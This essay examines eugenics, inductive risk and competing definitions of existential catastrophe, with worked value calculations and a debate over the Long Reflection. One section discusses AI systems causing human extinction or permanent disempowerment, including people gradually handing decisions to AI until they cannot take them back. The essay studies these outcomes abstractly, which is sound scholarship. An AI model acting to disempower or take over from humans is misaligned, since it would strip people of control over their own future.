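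This diagnosis fits the history well. It explains Wedgwood's complaint that officials inspected only the poor, and it applies whether or not the science was sound. But an unfair policy can become fairer by harming more people. Oklahoma could have met the Supreme Court's objection to its law by sterilising embezzlers as well as repeat thieves, but that would not have improved the law. Buchanan and his co-authors could reply that justice also limits what a state may demand of anyone. But then the law is wrong because it exceeds that limit, and it would still be wrong if the state shared the burden evenly.

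### Ranking lives

Dowries, prizes and operations all depended on somebody judging which births were desirable. *Genomic emancipation* therefore defines the core of eugenics as the idea that some traits are good and others bad for everyone, so society should make sure children have the good ones. Wilson (2020), in *Eugenics, Disability, and Bioethics*, stresses that eugenicists moved from judging traits to judging people. They believed that some people were more valuable than others as parents of the next generation, and that science could identify them.

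This diagnosis explains several cases that the others don't, including Clarke's compassion and the imaginary payments to light-skinned parents. But if it is stated too broadly, ordinary medicine would be wrong too. A woman who takes folic acid to reduce her baby's risk of spina bifida prefers one outcome to another, but she doesn't rank people or decide who may become a parent. A ranking also can't do much damage without the power to enforce it, which Galton's scale of civic worth never had.

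All five faults contributed to Carrie Buck's sterilization. The ranking made her future children look like a loss to Virginia, and false claims about heredity made that loss look certain. The law allowed the state to sterilize her by force, and because she was poor, she ended up with a lawyer who was working for the other side.

### The case for a liberal eugenics

Some philosophers think they can keep the aim of healthier or more capable children and remove everything that made eugenics wrong. Nicholas Agar calls this "liberal eugenics". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the case, parents would decide instead of the state, for the sake of their child or family instead of the nation. They could follow different ideals of a good life and would rely on modern genetics.

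The argument for selecting embryos begins with a duty most people accept, that parents must get treatment for a seriously ill child. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can now test their embryos, and if one has a fatal disease and another doesn't, it is hard to see why they should not choose the healthy one. Supporters think parents may also select for traits such as intelligence or temperament, because these can affect a life as much as some illnesses do. Julian Savulescu goes further, arguing that parents have a moral duty to choose the child with the best prospects, although the state shouldn't enforce it. Agar doubts that anyone can be so sure which child is best, since a child with an IQ of 160 might have fewer social opportunities than one with a more moderate score.

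Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that a duty to have the best child leads back to the conclusions of the old eugenicists. Under such a duty, parents in a sexist society ought to choose boys, because girls there have worse prospects. If parents could select skin colour, racism would give them a similar reason to prefer the colour of the dominant group. Sparrow predicts that parents in much of Europe, North America and Australia would be obliged to have tall white boys, probably with blond hair and blue eyes. Savulescu answers that society should respond to injustice by social means, not genetic ones. But parents who follow this advice give up some advantage for their own child to serve a social goal, whereas liberal eugenicists had promised to put the individual first.

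Sparrow's argument is strong against a duty to choose the best child but weaker against Agar's claim that parents may choose within limits, because Agar's claim doesn't require a single ranking of children.

Disability scholars object to the choices themselves. Marsha Saxton, who has spina bifida, and Adrienne Asch, who was blind, developed the expressivist objection. Wilson breaks it into three claims: prenatal testing serves mainly to find fetuses likely to have an impairment; doctors and others generally expect the woman to end the pregnancy if the test finds one; and that expectation implies that such a fetus is not worth carrying to term. The scholars argue that the practice therefore expresses a strongly negative view of people who live with the impairment.

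The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock replies that a couple can want to avoid having a disabled child without valuing disabled people less, just as a woman can take folic acid without insulting anyone who has spina bifida. Wilson answers that folic acid protects a wanted pregnancy, while selective abortion ends one because of a single trait. Asch described it as demoralising to struggle daily against social obstacles and then learn that society would rather prevent the births of people like her than remove the obstacles.

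Steinbock is right about individual couples, whose reasons differ and may have more to do with money or exhaustion than with their opinion of disabled people. The objection is stronger against public programmes. *Autonomy and prevention* (2024) discusses the geneticist Angus Clarke, who examined two justifications for screening programmes that aim to reduce the number of births with a condition. These were sparing children serious suffering and saving society the cost of lifelong care. He found both inadequate. Virginia's hospital board had made the same argument about cost in 1923.

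Free choices can also affect other people when many parents make the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that roughly 80 to 90 per cent of parents end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of certain disorders. Some disability scholars fear that as these groups shrink, governments will cut the services they depend on. Liberal eugenics does not involve compulsory operations, but a parent who refuses a test may still face pressure from doctors and get less help afterwards.

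### Barker's three mistakes

Barker's essay for the Eugenics Archive offers a way to examine science and values together. He starts from a widely held view that scientists should rely on evidence and logic to decide what to believe, and bring in values when they decide how to act. On this view, a eugenicist could have made any of three mistakes:

1. letting value judgements settle a scientific belief
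2. relying on weak evidence or reasoning, with or without the influence of values
3. acting on the wrong values

Barker applies the list to Clarke. It is hard to establish whether Clarke's values led him to believe that his tests measured hereditary intelligence, but his evidence for that belief was weak by today's standards. His clearest mistake was the third on the list, because his recommendation, however kindly meant, would have had thousands of people sterilised against their will for low scores.

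The scheme is more realistic than a search for one root cause because it allows for several faults at once. But Barker thinks it is too simple, mainly because it assumes that scientists can form beliefs first and add values later. Concepts such as intelligence contain values from the start, as Wolverton's test results showed. A psychologist could therefore score every test impartially and gather excellent evidence that the results run in families, yet still be measuring a prejudice.

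He adds that evidence and logic alone often can't determine how much evidence is enough. If a test could do harm when used in decisions about reproduction, that is a reason to demand stronger evidence for it than for a test with less serious uses.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. A mistake about the drug could kill someone, so scientists need much stronger evidence before accepting that it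 is safe.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis is, say, 80 per cent likely and let other people decide what to do. The same finding may be relevant to many decisions, and a scientist can't know how serious a mistake would be in all of them. Jeffrey's division of labour is also politically attractive, because it leaves decisions about other people's lives to officials whom voters can remove.

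Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent must first accept that 80 per cent is the right figure, which raises the same question about sufficient evidence. Heather Douglas took the reply further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, which Barker cites. She showed that scientists make choices that risk error long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Pathologists risk a false alarm if they count doubtful slides as tumours, and risk missing a danger if they leave them out.

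The Kallikak study was full of such choices. Whenever Kite had only a neighbour's memory of a dead relative, she could write "feeble-minded" or "undetermined". Even a careful probability from Goddard would have depended on hundreds of her decisions. Jeffrey is right that scientists should state their uncertainty and need not choose the policy, but a probability reached this way still depends on value judgements.

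Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence scientists should demand, but not to take the place of evidence. For example, the harm of wrongful sterilisation is a reason to check a diagnosis again, but wanting lower taxes doesn't justify believing that poor people have defective genes.

### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation shows how the costs of error affect the evidence needed. Let p be the probability that a warning is true. Let C be the cost of acting on a false warning, and L the loss from failing to act on a true one. Count the cost of a correct decision as zero. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Acting has the lower expected cost when

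pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

The table shows this threshold for several values of L. C is 1 in the middle column and 0.1 in the last column, where officials ignore nine-tenths of the harm to the people they act against.

| Loss from wrongly failing to act (L) | Threshold when C = 1 | Threshold when C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
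| 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If acting on a false warning is as bad as ignoring a true one, a warning justifies action only when it is more likely true than false. When the predicted disaster is 999 times as bad as the harm of acting wrongly, a probability just above 1 in 1,000 is enough. If officials also ignore most of the harm to the policy's victims, they need a probability of only 1 in 10,000. A forecaster can therefore justify drastic measures on very weak evidence by describing a large enough disaster.

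Holmes's opinion in Buck v. Bell shifted both numbers in favour of sterilisation. In a passage that Anomaly quotes, Holmes lowered C by calling the operation a lesser sacrifice, "often not felt to be such by those concerned", and raised L by saying it would keep the country from "being swamped with incompetence". Priddy's warning about Buck's descendants had already raised L at the trial.

The formula also makes policies like Virginia's look better than they should, because it assumes that acting on a true warning does no harm and always works. Sterilisation harms the patient whether the warning is true or false. If a measure does harm H in either case and prevents a loss D when the warning is true, its expected benefit exceeds its harm only when p is greater than H/D. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, p must exceed H/(eD). In the earlier single-gene example, e was about 0.17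 after one generation, which makes the threshold almost six times as high as for a measure that prevents the whole loss.

Even a corrected threshold adds up gains and losses without accounting for who bears them, so a policy can pass it and still be unjust in the way *From Chance to Choice* describes. Someone who believes a state may never sterilise an unwilling person will reject the calculation however large L is. If the warning is that a population's quality is falling, nobody can estimate p without first deciding what counts as quality.

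## Which value judgements are built into definitions of existential catastrophe?

The larger a predicted disaster, the weaker the evidence a forecaster needs to make drastic action look worthwhile. An existential catastrophe is an extreme case because the loss includes most of the good possible in humanity's future. Nobody can observe a future that never happens, so any estimate of the loss depends on what a researcher thinks that future would have been worth.

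Researchers usually count premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe. Most also count some events that people would survive but that would be about as bad, and somebody has to judge which events are that bad. An estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe therefore combines a prediction with a value judgement, as the eugenicists' forecast of falling population quality did.

### Bostrom's two definitions

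In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumanity, a form of life far more capable than present humans. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

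Bostrom saw that this scheme depended on values. "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks," he wrote, though he thought some would qualify on most reasonable views. One was a world ruled by a single computer copy of a human mind that arranged everything to suit itself. He left open a less clear case. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If "desirable" refers especially to them, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died.

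The definitions of bangs and crunches also depend on value judgements. Bostrom acknowledged that his definition of a bang assumed that being alive is no worse than not existing. A crunch is a disaster only if becoming posthuman is very valuable. This is a central belief of transhumanism, the view that using technology to change human nature radically is possible and desirable. Bostrom classed dysgenic pressures as a possible cause of a crunch, though he expected other developments to overtake such a slow process.

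Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition. An existential risk now threatened either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The new classes were:

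| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, but later events ruin them for good |

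Bostrom called the tests for extinction and stagnation purely descriptive, and the tests for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination normative. He concluded that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion", and compared it with democracy. A jar of pebbles clearly isn't a democracy, but deciding whether some real governments are democracies requires a value judgement.

He was right that the test for stagnation is descriptive. An economist could in principle work out whether a society's productivity was close to the feasible maximum without approving or disapproving of it. But putting stagnation on the same list as extinction requires judging that falling short of that maximum is a terrible loss. Deciding who should have children likewise required a value judgement that couldn't be derived from Charles Clarke's test scores.

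Bostrom included stagnation because he thought mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He stated that this argument assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they exist yet. He also wrote that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

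### From potential to expected value

The word "permanent" in Bostrom's definitions makes it hard to classify a catastrophe from which humanity might still recover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It would be odd not to call this an existential catastrophe, since people have every reason to try to prevent it. But if humanity did escape and recover, the destruction of its potential would not have been permanent.

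Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed to call any event an existential catastrophe if it "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. By this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe because it makes good outcomes very unlikely, whatever happens later. Humanity's escape would be a separate event that greatly increases expected value, which they called an "existential eucatastrophe". By "value" they meant "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". They didn't say who "we" are, or what to do if people in that group want different things.

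In *The precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an article by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. He distinguished three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". He deliberately left the threshold vague, requiring only that most of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain.

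Ord's definition can cover events that nobody experiences as a disaster. Convergence Analysis reports that he thought irrevocably giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeded its present state. He compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who may not suffer at the time but loses a great deal later. The comparison will persuade people who already believe that new technology would do for civilisation what schooling does for a child. Another of his examples of a dystopia that its inhabitants might want is a world permanently committed to one fundamentalist religion, which believers in that religion might call a success.

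### Greaves's survey

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compared these approaches and several alternatives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, grouping them by whether they depend on extinction, realised value, expected value or potential.

The simplest definition would cover only human extinction. Greaves found two faults in it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. Second, the boundary of the species may not matter. If humans evolved into a new species, or artificial beings replaced them, there might be no loss as long as the successors were also intelligent and sentient (able to have feelings). She therefore changed the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

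Even this version leaves out events that worry researchers just as much. After a nuclear war, a small population might survive at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A dictatorship might take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

A definition based on realised value would include these cases, because it would count any event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But people living through a takeover couldn't be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since even the most secure dictatorship might fall within a decade. The definition could also count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across a road would be one if the short delay changed which children were later born and,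 through them, brought a permanent dictatorship to power a century afterwards.

A definition based on expected value avoids this result, because nobody helping a stranger across a road has reason to expect a dictatorship. However, it requires care with probabilities. Greaves imagined a dictatorship that uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Ordinary people hope to overthrow it until they learn the truth. Their estimate of the future's value then falls sharply, so a simple calculation would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves preferred to ask what each event would cause. The discovery doesn't make the regime any more secure, so only the takeover counts.

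Greaves preferred to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She measured the fraction against what humanity would lose if it went extinct immediately and painlessly. She suggested 90 per cent as a large fraction, but thought 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

Definitions that require a permanent loss exclude temporary losses that are otherwise similar. Greaves described a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people who live lives of torture and leave no descendants. By 2200 the world is back to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss is as large as that from extinction, but it is not permanent. She thought it might make sense to leave such a case out because it is unrealistic and would distract from the dangers that researchers worry about. That reason is practical and doesn't imply that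 the torture would be any less bad.

Greaves concluded that definitions based on potential add nothing. If "potential" means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of ending leaves humanity's potential intact, since the best future could still happen. If it means what humanity could expect by following the best possible course, the definition excludes many dictatorships, because researchers fear them as cases in which humanity won't behave well. Greaves argued that once "potential" takes proper account of probabilities, it amounts to expected value.

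The table lists the main value judgements that each approach requires.

| Approach | Value judgements needed |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Which successors count as humanity, and whether their absence would be a loss |
| Realised value | How good the actual future is, how good it would otherwise have been, and how large a loss is enough |
| Expected value | How good every possible future is, and how large a loss is enough |
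| Potential | Which possible futures are desirable, and how many of them an event must remove |

### A worked example

Greaves's formula shows how these judgements affect the classification of an event. With a threshold of 90 per cent, an event is an existential catastrophe if

value before − value after > 0.9 × (value before − value if extinct)

If extinction has an expected value of 0 and humanity is heading for a good future with an expected value of 100, then an event that leaves the future with an expected value below 10 qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

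Now suppose that a dictatorship takes over. The future is worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if people overthrow it, which has a probability of 1 per cent. The expected value is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

The loss is about 94 per cent, so the takeover qualifies even though escape is possible.

Two researchers could agree on every fact about a stable world in which people live by farming and simple crafts for a billion years, and still value it differently. One values it at 2 because she compares it with a civilisation spread across many planets, while the other values it at 80 because its people are healthy, free and fond of one another.

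| Event | Value afterwards | Loss | Qualifies at 90%? | Qualifies at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 5.95 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| Low-technology world, valued at 2 | 2 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| The same world, valued at 30 | 30 | 70% | No | Yes |
| The same world, valued at 80 | 80 | 20% | No | No |

More research on farming wouldn't settle the disagreement, just as birth statistics couldn't settle the one between Fisher and Schiller over skilled workers.

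The result also depends on how good the future looked before the event. Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity's present prospects are worth 50, and that overthrowing the dictatorship would only restore them. The takeover then leaves an expected value of 5.45, a loss of 89 per cent, which is just short of the threshold. The optimist and the pessimist agree about the regime, but only the optimist would call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

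Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that later losing the last hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe. In the optimist's example, however, that loss would reduce expected value by only 16 per cent, from 5.95 to 5. Their verdict holds if life under the regime is worth nothing, because the expected value of 1 after the takeover then comes entirely from the chance of escape, and losing that chance removes all of it.

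### Missing people, suffering and successors

All the figures in the example rest on the assumption that the future is worth more than extinction. Whether it is, and by how much, depends partly on population axiology, a theory of how good outcomes are when they differ in who exists and how many people there are.

Bostrom's lowest estimate shows how much this matters. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lives about a hundred years, there could be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save an expected 100 million lives. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, the same reduction in risk saves an expected 80. The second calculation would appeal to some people with a person-affecting view, according to which an outcome is worse only if it is worse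 for somebody. On such a view, it is hard to say who is worse off if future people never exist.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives another example of how theories diverge. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. One policy would raise everybody to 2, while another would leave them at 1 and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, favours creating the new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Average utilitarianism always favours raising everybody to 2, because the average under the other policy stays below 1.5.

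Tarsney and Thomas also found a reason why the two theories might agree in practice. An average over everyone who ever lives must include people in the past and probably animals too. Suppose this background population has N members with an average welfare of c. Adding n people with a welfare of w changes the overall average by

n(w − c) / (N + n)

If the background population is much larger than the number of new people, doubling the number of new people nearly doubles their effect on average welfare. Average utilitarians would then also have reason to care about a large future population, provided its members had higher welfare than the background average. This approximation fails if the future population outnumbers the background population, as it might if people settled many planets. The argument doesn't apply to person-affecting views, because Tarsney and Thomas compared populations only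 by how many individuals had each level of welfare.

The weight given to suffering can determine whether the future has positive or negative value. Suppose the future would contain 150 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. If they count equally, the future is worth 150 − 50 = 100. If suffering counts four times as much, the future is worth 150 − 200 = −50, and extinction, valued at 0, would be better.

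Greaves's formula then gives absurd results. The loss an event must exceed becomes 0.9 × (−50), or −45. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −45, so it would count as an existential catastrophe, while extinction would not. Greaves states that her definition assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad, and that anyone who disagrees needs a different benchmark. Some people do disagree, because of the weight they give to suffering or because of the harm humans do to other animals.

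Definitions also differ on who could take humanity's place. Bostrom defined intelligent life by its capacity for language, science, technology and a culture that builds up over time. Greaves added sentience. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord extended "humanity" to any "new kinds of moral agents" that people might create, meaning beings who can respond to moral reasons.

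These differences matter if machines that do excellent science but feel nothing replace human beings. Under Bostrom's definition, intelligent life would have survived, though he would call the outcome a flawed realisation because nobody would be there to enjoy it. Under Greaves's definition of extinction, intelligent life would have died out. Bostrom also thought that permanently preventing human beings from transforming their own biology might be an existential catastrophe, whereas someone who wants people to remain as they are would see it as avoiding a danger.

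### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argued that the most influential definitions of existential catastrophe rest on one set of values. They called it the "techno-utopian approach" and said it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism, and strong longtermism. They described strong longtermism as sometimes requiring people to choose whatever they expect to be best for the long-run future. They acknowledged that some works in this tradition don't explicitly support every part of the approach, but found much of it in the most widely read ones. In their clearest example, people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's 2013 definition puts that world in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

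Cremer and Kemp thought the newer definitions could make matters worse, even though they might seem more neutral because they don't mention technological maturity. An abstract word such as "value" or "potential", they argued, can hide a moral assumption, sometimes even from the researcher who makes it. Ord's formal definition doesn't favour any particular future, but they pointed out that the last chapter of his book dwells on transhumanist expansion into space. They also complained that he treated a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why humanity needed farming to fulfil its potential.

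Cremer and Kemp gave Bostrom credit for stating his values more openly, since readers can reject an assumption they can see. Galton's critics could likewise dispute his list of good qualities, but Davenport's charts showed only his fieldworkers' verdicts.

Cremer and Kemp also objected to the order in which Ord wanted humanity to act. He proposed first reducing existential risk to a very low level, and only then holding a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. They argued that people must know what their potential is before they can identify threats to it. They also doubted that anyone could reduce the risks without choosing between values. Slowing technological progress, for example, is a threat to someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology, but may be a sensible precaution to someone who doesn't.

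They also thought the definitions too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. None specifies how much potential an event must destroy, or how likely the loss must be to last. Greaves's choice of 90 or 50 per cent would partly address this complaint, but researchers would still have to put a value on each future before applying either figure.

### How far people agree

The main reply to this criticism is that people with very different values agree on the worst cases. Bostrom listed several reasons for opposing extinction that don't depend on utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams regarded the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves loyalty. Others may feel a duty to hand on what their ancestors left them, or believe that people have no right to destroy what God created. Bostrom also expected most people to agree that humanity would have failed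 dismally if a small population lived in misery in a ruined environment while powerful technology lay unused.

Cremer and Kemp granted that most people would want to avoid extinction and that almost nobody would choose to live through a nuclear winter. But they cited Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. She and Bostrom could support the same programme to deflect asteroids, but she would have no reason to accept his figure of 100 million lives. People can therefore agree that extinction is bad and still disagree about how much they should sacrifice to make it slightly less likely.

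The objection that potential must come first also has a partial answer. Bostrom argued that people who are unsure what is valuable should keep their options open and improve their ability to judge. A student who hasn't chosen a career can still see that a fatal accident would rule out every career, and the same reasoning applies to extinction. It doesn't help much when every option closes off something, as when the student has to choose between medical school and a music conservatory. A permanent worldwide ban on a dangerous technology would remove some futures to protect others, and whoever proposed it would need to say which were worth more.

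Bostrom also suggested that, under moral uncertainty, people have a reason to prevent an event if they don't know whether it would be bad but are sure it wouldn't be good. This rule is sensible when nobody sees any benefit in the event, but it doesn't settle whether to prevent the low-technology world, which some people would consider very good.

Greaves argues that even a purely descriptive definition depends on value judgements, because anyone who replaces evaluative words with descriptive ones relies on their own values to decide which cases the new words should cover. The list "extinction, loss of agriculture and world dictatorship", for example, contains no word like "desirable", but someone still had to decide that losing agriculture belonged on it. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a descriptive definition could have advantages. One possible advantage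 was that some scientific discussions discourage evaluative language. She was not convinced. The only descriptive definitions available were based on extinction, and they omitted permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse.

In response to the same difficulty, Cremer and Kemp instead proposed studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethical question of what makes a society good.

### Extinction and disempowerment in research on AI

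The distinction matters in AI research, where some writers fear that people could survive but lose control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. It defines extinction as the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, and disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it.

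They insisted that evidence for one outcome isn't automatically evidence for another. An AI system that brought down the world's financial and communication networks would cause terrible harm, but people live in many places and some depend much less on those networks. To show that extinction would follow, a researcher would have to explain why nobody could adapt and survive. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to systems that seemed more reliable, and remain healthy and prosperous while they lost the ability to take those decisions back.

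Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledged that classifying disempowerment as existential involves normative judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. They represented human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but warned that they had no calibrated way to measure it and hadn't settled how to treat influence that is unevenly shared. If a few officials kept full control of the AI systems while everyone else lost any say, a researcher could score that world high or low, depending on whether the researcher counted the officials' influence as humanity's. Galton left a similar gap in his scale of civic worth.

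Judging disempowerment by the loss of human influence can also conflict with judging it by expected value. Greaves thought a takeover by artificial beings need not be an existential catastrophe if the future still contained many beings with good lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the same takeover permanent disempowerment if surviving humans lost all influence forever, however happy the artificial beings were. They would call the loss existential only if it curtailed humanity's future potential, which again depends on whether the artificial beings count as part of humanity's future.

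Some researchers do not distinguish extinction from other existential catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes and their likelihood, starts from Bostrom's 2013 definition but considers only the existential risks that relate to extinction, and so treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable. This is harmless in a review that explains its usage, but it can mislead people elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp complained that journalists repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six, as the probability of human extinction. His estimate also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, so part of it depends on his judgement of which surviving societies would have little or no value.

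## Who decides what a desirable long-term future is?

Someone whose hopes for humanity differ from Ord's would disagree with him about which surviving societies count as failures. Most writers on the long-term future favour one of four aims: a technologically advanced posthuman future, a sustainable human society that survives indefinitely, a plural world with no single goal, or a delay in choosing.

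### Four aims

People who hope for a posthuman future value lives that are longer, happier and more capable than any human life so far. Bostrom is their best-known philosopher, and Ord shares some of their hope. He told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that people's best experiences give some idea of what everyday life could become. On this view, humanity fails if it stays roughly as it is, even if people live comfortably.

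Cremer and Kemp consider this aim unrepresentative. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey can't show how many non-members would agree with them, and Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but it wrote in 2024 that never building such systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". The philosopher Émile Torres quotes this statement in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* and disagrees. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and would rather spend the money on ecosystems, poverty and health care.

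Torres believes "we should value our species as an end in itself", so the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would be a failure even if more capable beings took over. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, also defends a liveable future for humans but puts more weight on justice. It would count a future as a failure if humanity survived by preserving the institutions that now cause poverty and environmental ruin.

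Even a society that wanted only to stay on Earth would eventually need advanced technology. Ord pointed out to Fitch that the brightening Sun will kill all life on Earth in about a billion years unless somebody intervenes. But that is too far away to be a reason to hurry.

Supporters of a plural world want different communities to be free to live by different standards, and would count it as a failure if any group permanently imposed its way of life on everyone. Ord told Fitch that it might be best to settle millions of worlds and let each decide what to do. *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* gives a philosophical reason for pluralism, drawing on Larry Temkin and Ruth Chang. Chang argues that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor exactly equal to it. Someone choosing between life as a nurse and life as a violinist may find neither better. If the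 two were exactly equal, a small pay rise for nurses would make nursing the better choice, but it usually doesn't. If the same is true of whole civilisations, no single scale can rank them.

Pluralists still need some common rules. Ord thought that separate civilisations might need a constitution to keep them from destroying one another. Somebody would also have to decide whether a world should be allowed to enslave its own inhabitants.

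Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, are the main defenders of postponing the choice. They value the chance to decide later with more knowledge. Postponement would fail if people made an irreversible decision too early or if a catastrophe left nobody to decide.

### The Long Reflection

Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe before holding the Long Reflection. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes a third stage from *The Precipice*, in which humanity would set out to achieve its potential. Ord described the Long Reflection to Fitch as a public conversation that might last for centuries and that people could join if they wished. They would discuss questions such as how to govern other planets and whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common.

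Other supporters have suggested much longer periods. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes a proposal from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that ordinary local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argued, would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. He added that citizens of that static world might come to think it ideal, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

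Readers debated his argument in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion. One replied that people could still make many changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as they avoided irreversible ones. Another answered that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if cost is no object. A third said that a government might fund research on Alzheimer's disease, but could hardly forbid every treatment that extended life beyond 120 years until philosophers had decided whether an ageless society was desirable.

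This example shows a difficulty in Ord's proposal. If the Long Reflection is only a conversation people may join, it can't stop everyone else from settling the question in the meantime through what they buy, build and invent. If it has the power to stop them, whoever holds that power has already made one of the largest decisions about humanity's future. Several readers thought even a static world would be better than the alternatives they feared, such as destruction by AI. That is a reason to accept the sacrifice, but the sacrifice would be just as large.

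### Better futures and viatopia

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argued that avoiding catastrophe is only part of securing a good future. Let S be the probability that humanity avoids extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. Let F be the value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add (1 − S)F to expected value, and making every surviving future as good as possible would add S(1 − F).

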